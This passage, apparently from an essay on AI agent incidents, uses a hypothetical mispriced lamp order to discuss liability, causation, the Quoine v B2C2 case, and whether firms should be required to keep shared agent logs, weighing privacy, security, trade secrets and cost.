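A supplier can cause a loss without being liable for it. In a typical negligence claim, the retailer would have to prove that the supplier owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Counterfactual replay helps mainly with causation. If the contract told the retailer to confirm every cost before using it, the supplier might owe nothing, even though correcting its file would have prevented the loss.

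Civil courts in England and the United States usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the retailer's hypothetical reruns, at least 97 percent of the failures depended on the faulty file, which is well above that standard. A court that divided the loss between supplier and retailer would usually also consider how careless each had been. Shapley shares don't measure carelessness, so the court would have no reason to copy them.

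Even the size of the loss depends on whether the third firm would have bought the 500 lamps at $60.00. If it would have, the retailer lost $27,000. If it would have bought none, the retailer lost about $17,000, because it received $3,000 for lamps that cost $20,000. The best evidence of what the third firm would have done is in its own records.

The third firm's knowledge could matter too, because in many countries a seller can cancel a sale if the buyer knew the price was a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this question for automated trading in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled the trades. The majority ruled against Quoine. Because the programs followed fixed rules, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, and they found that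 the programmer had not known of any mistake.

That approach is harder to apply to a language model, whose programmer can't predict each purchase. If the purchasing agent wrote "this price is probably an error" before placing its order, the retailer's lawyers would want that line as evidence. The third firm therefore has a financial reason not to log its agent's reasoning.

### Should shared records be compulsory?

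The best argument for a legal duty is that if firms choose what to log, those with the most damaging evidence have the most reason not to keep it. A contract can solve this problem between the supplier and the retailer, but the retailer has no contract with strangers who read its shop page. It is also too late to agree on a common identifier after a loss has occurred. A legal duty could require firms to log in advance, use common identifiers, and hand over the relevant records after a serious incident.

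Privacy is a serious objection because agents' logs can contain customers' messages or job applicants' histories. The CAT partly addresses this by keeping names apart from the linked records and requiring a specific reason to look them up. This works less well for free text, which can identify a customer without a name, as in a complaint about a delivery to the only blind pianist in a village.

A central store of logs would also attract attackers, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that criminals could steal agents' IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Firms could reduce this risk by keeping the text of the logs themselves and sending only identifiers, times and protected hashes to a shared index. An investigator could then find which firms hold the relevant records and check that nobody had altered them. The index would still reveal which companies deal with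 one another, so it would need protection too.

Trade secrets need a different safeguard, since the retailer and the third firm may be competitors. A neutral investigator could read both firms' logs and publish only the findings, as METR did after the Hugging Face intrusion. But outsiders can't fully check conclusions drawn from secret evidence, so Ezell and colleagues recommend ways to keep such investigations accountable, such as publishing part of the data.

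The CAT's low cost per event doesn't show that agent logs would be cheap, because CAT records are short and an agent's input can run to thousands of words. The retailer could still afford the storage. Changing software, employing staff and answering requests would probably cost more, especially for a small firm. Legislators could limit the duty to agents that spend money above some threshold, control important services, or make decisions about people's jobs and credit. The lamp order might then fall below the threshold, in which case the retailer would have to rely on its contracts.

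Firms may also fear that helping an investigation will expose them to lawsuits, and Ezell and colleagues report that uncertainty about liability already discourages firms from keeping thorough records. US aviation law addresses a similar problem by barring lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though they can generally use its investigators' factual findings. A rule like this for AI incidents would let the retailer's lawyers use the logs in court but not the investigator's conclusion about what caused the $6.00 price.
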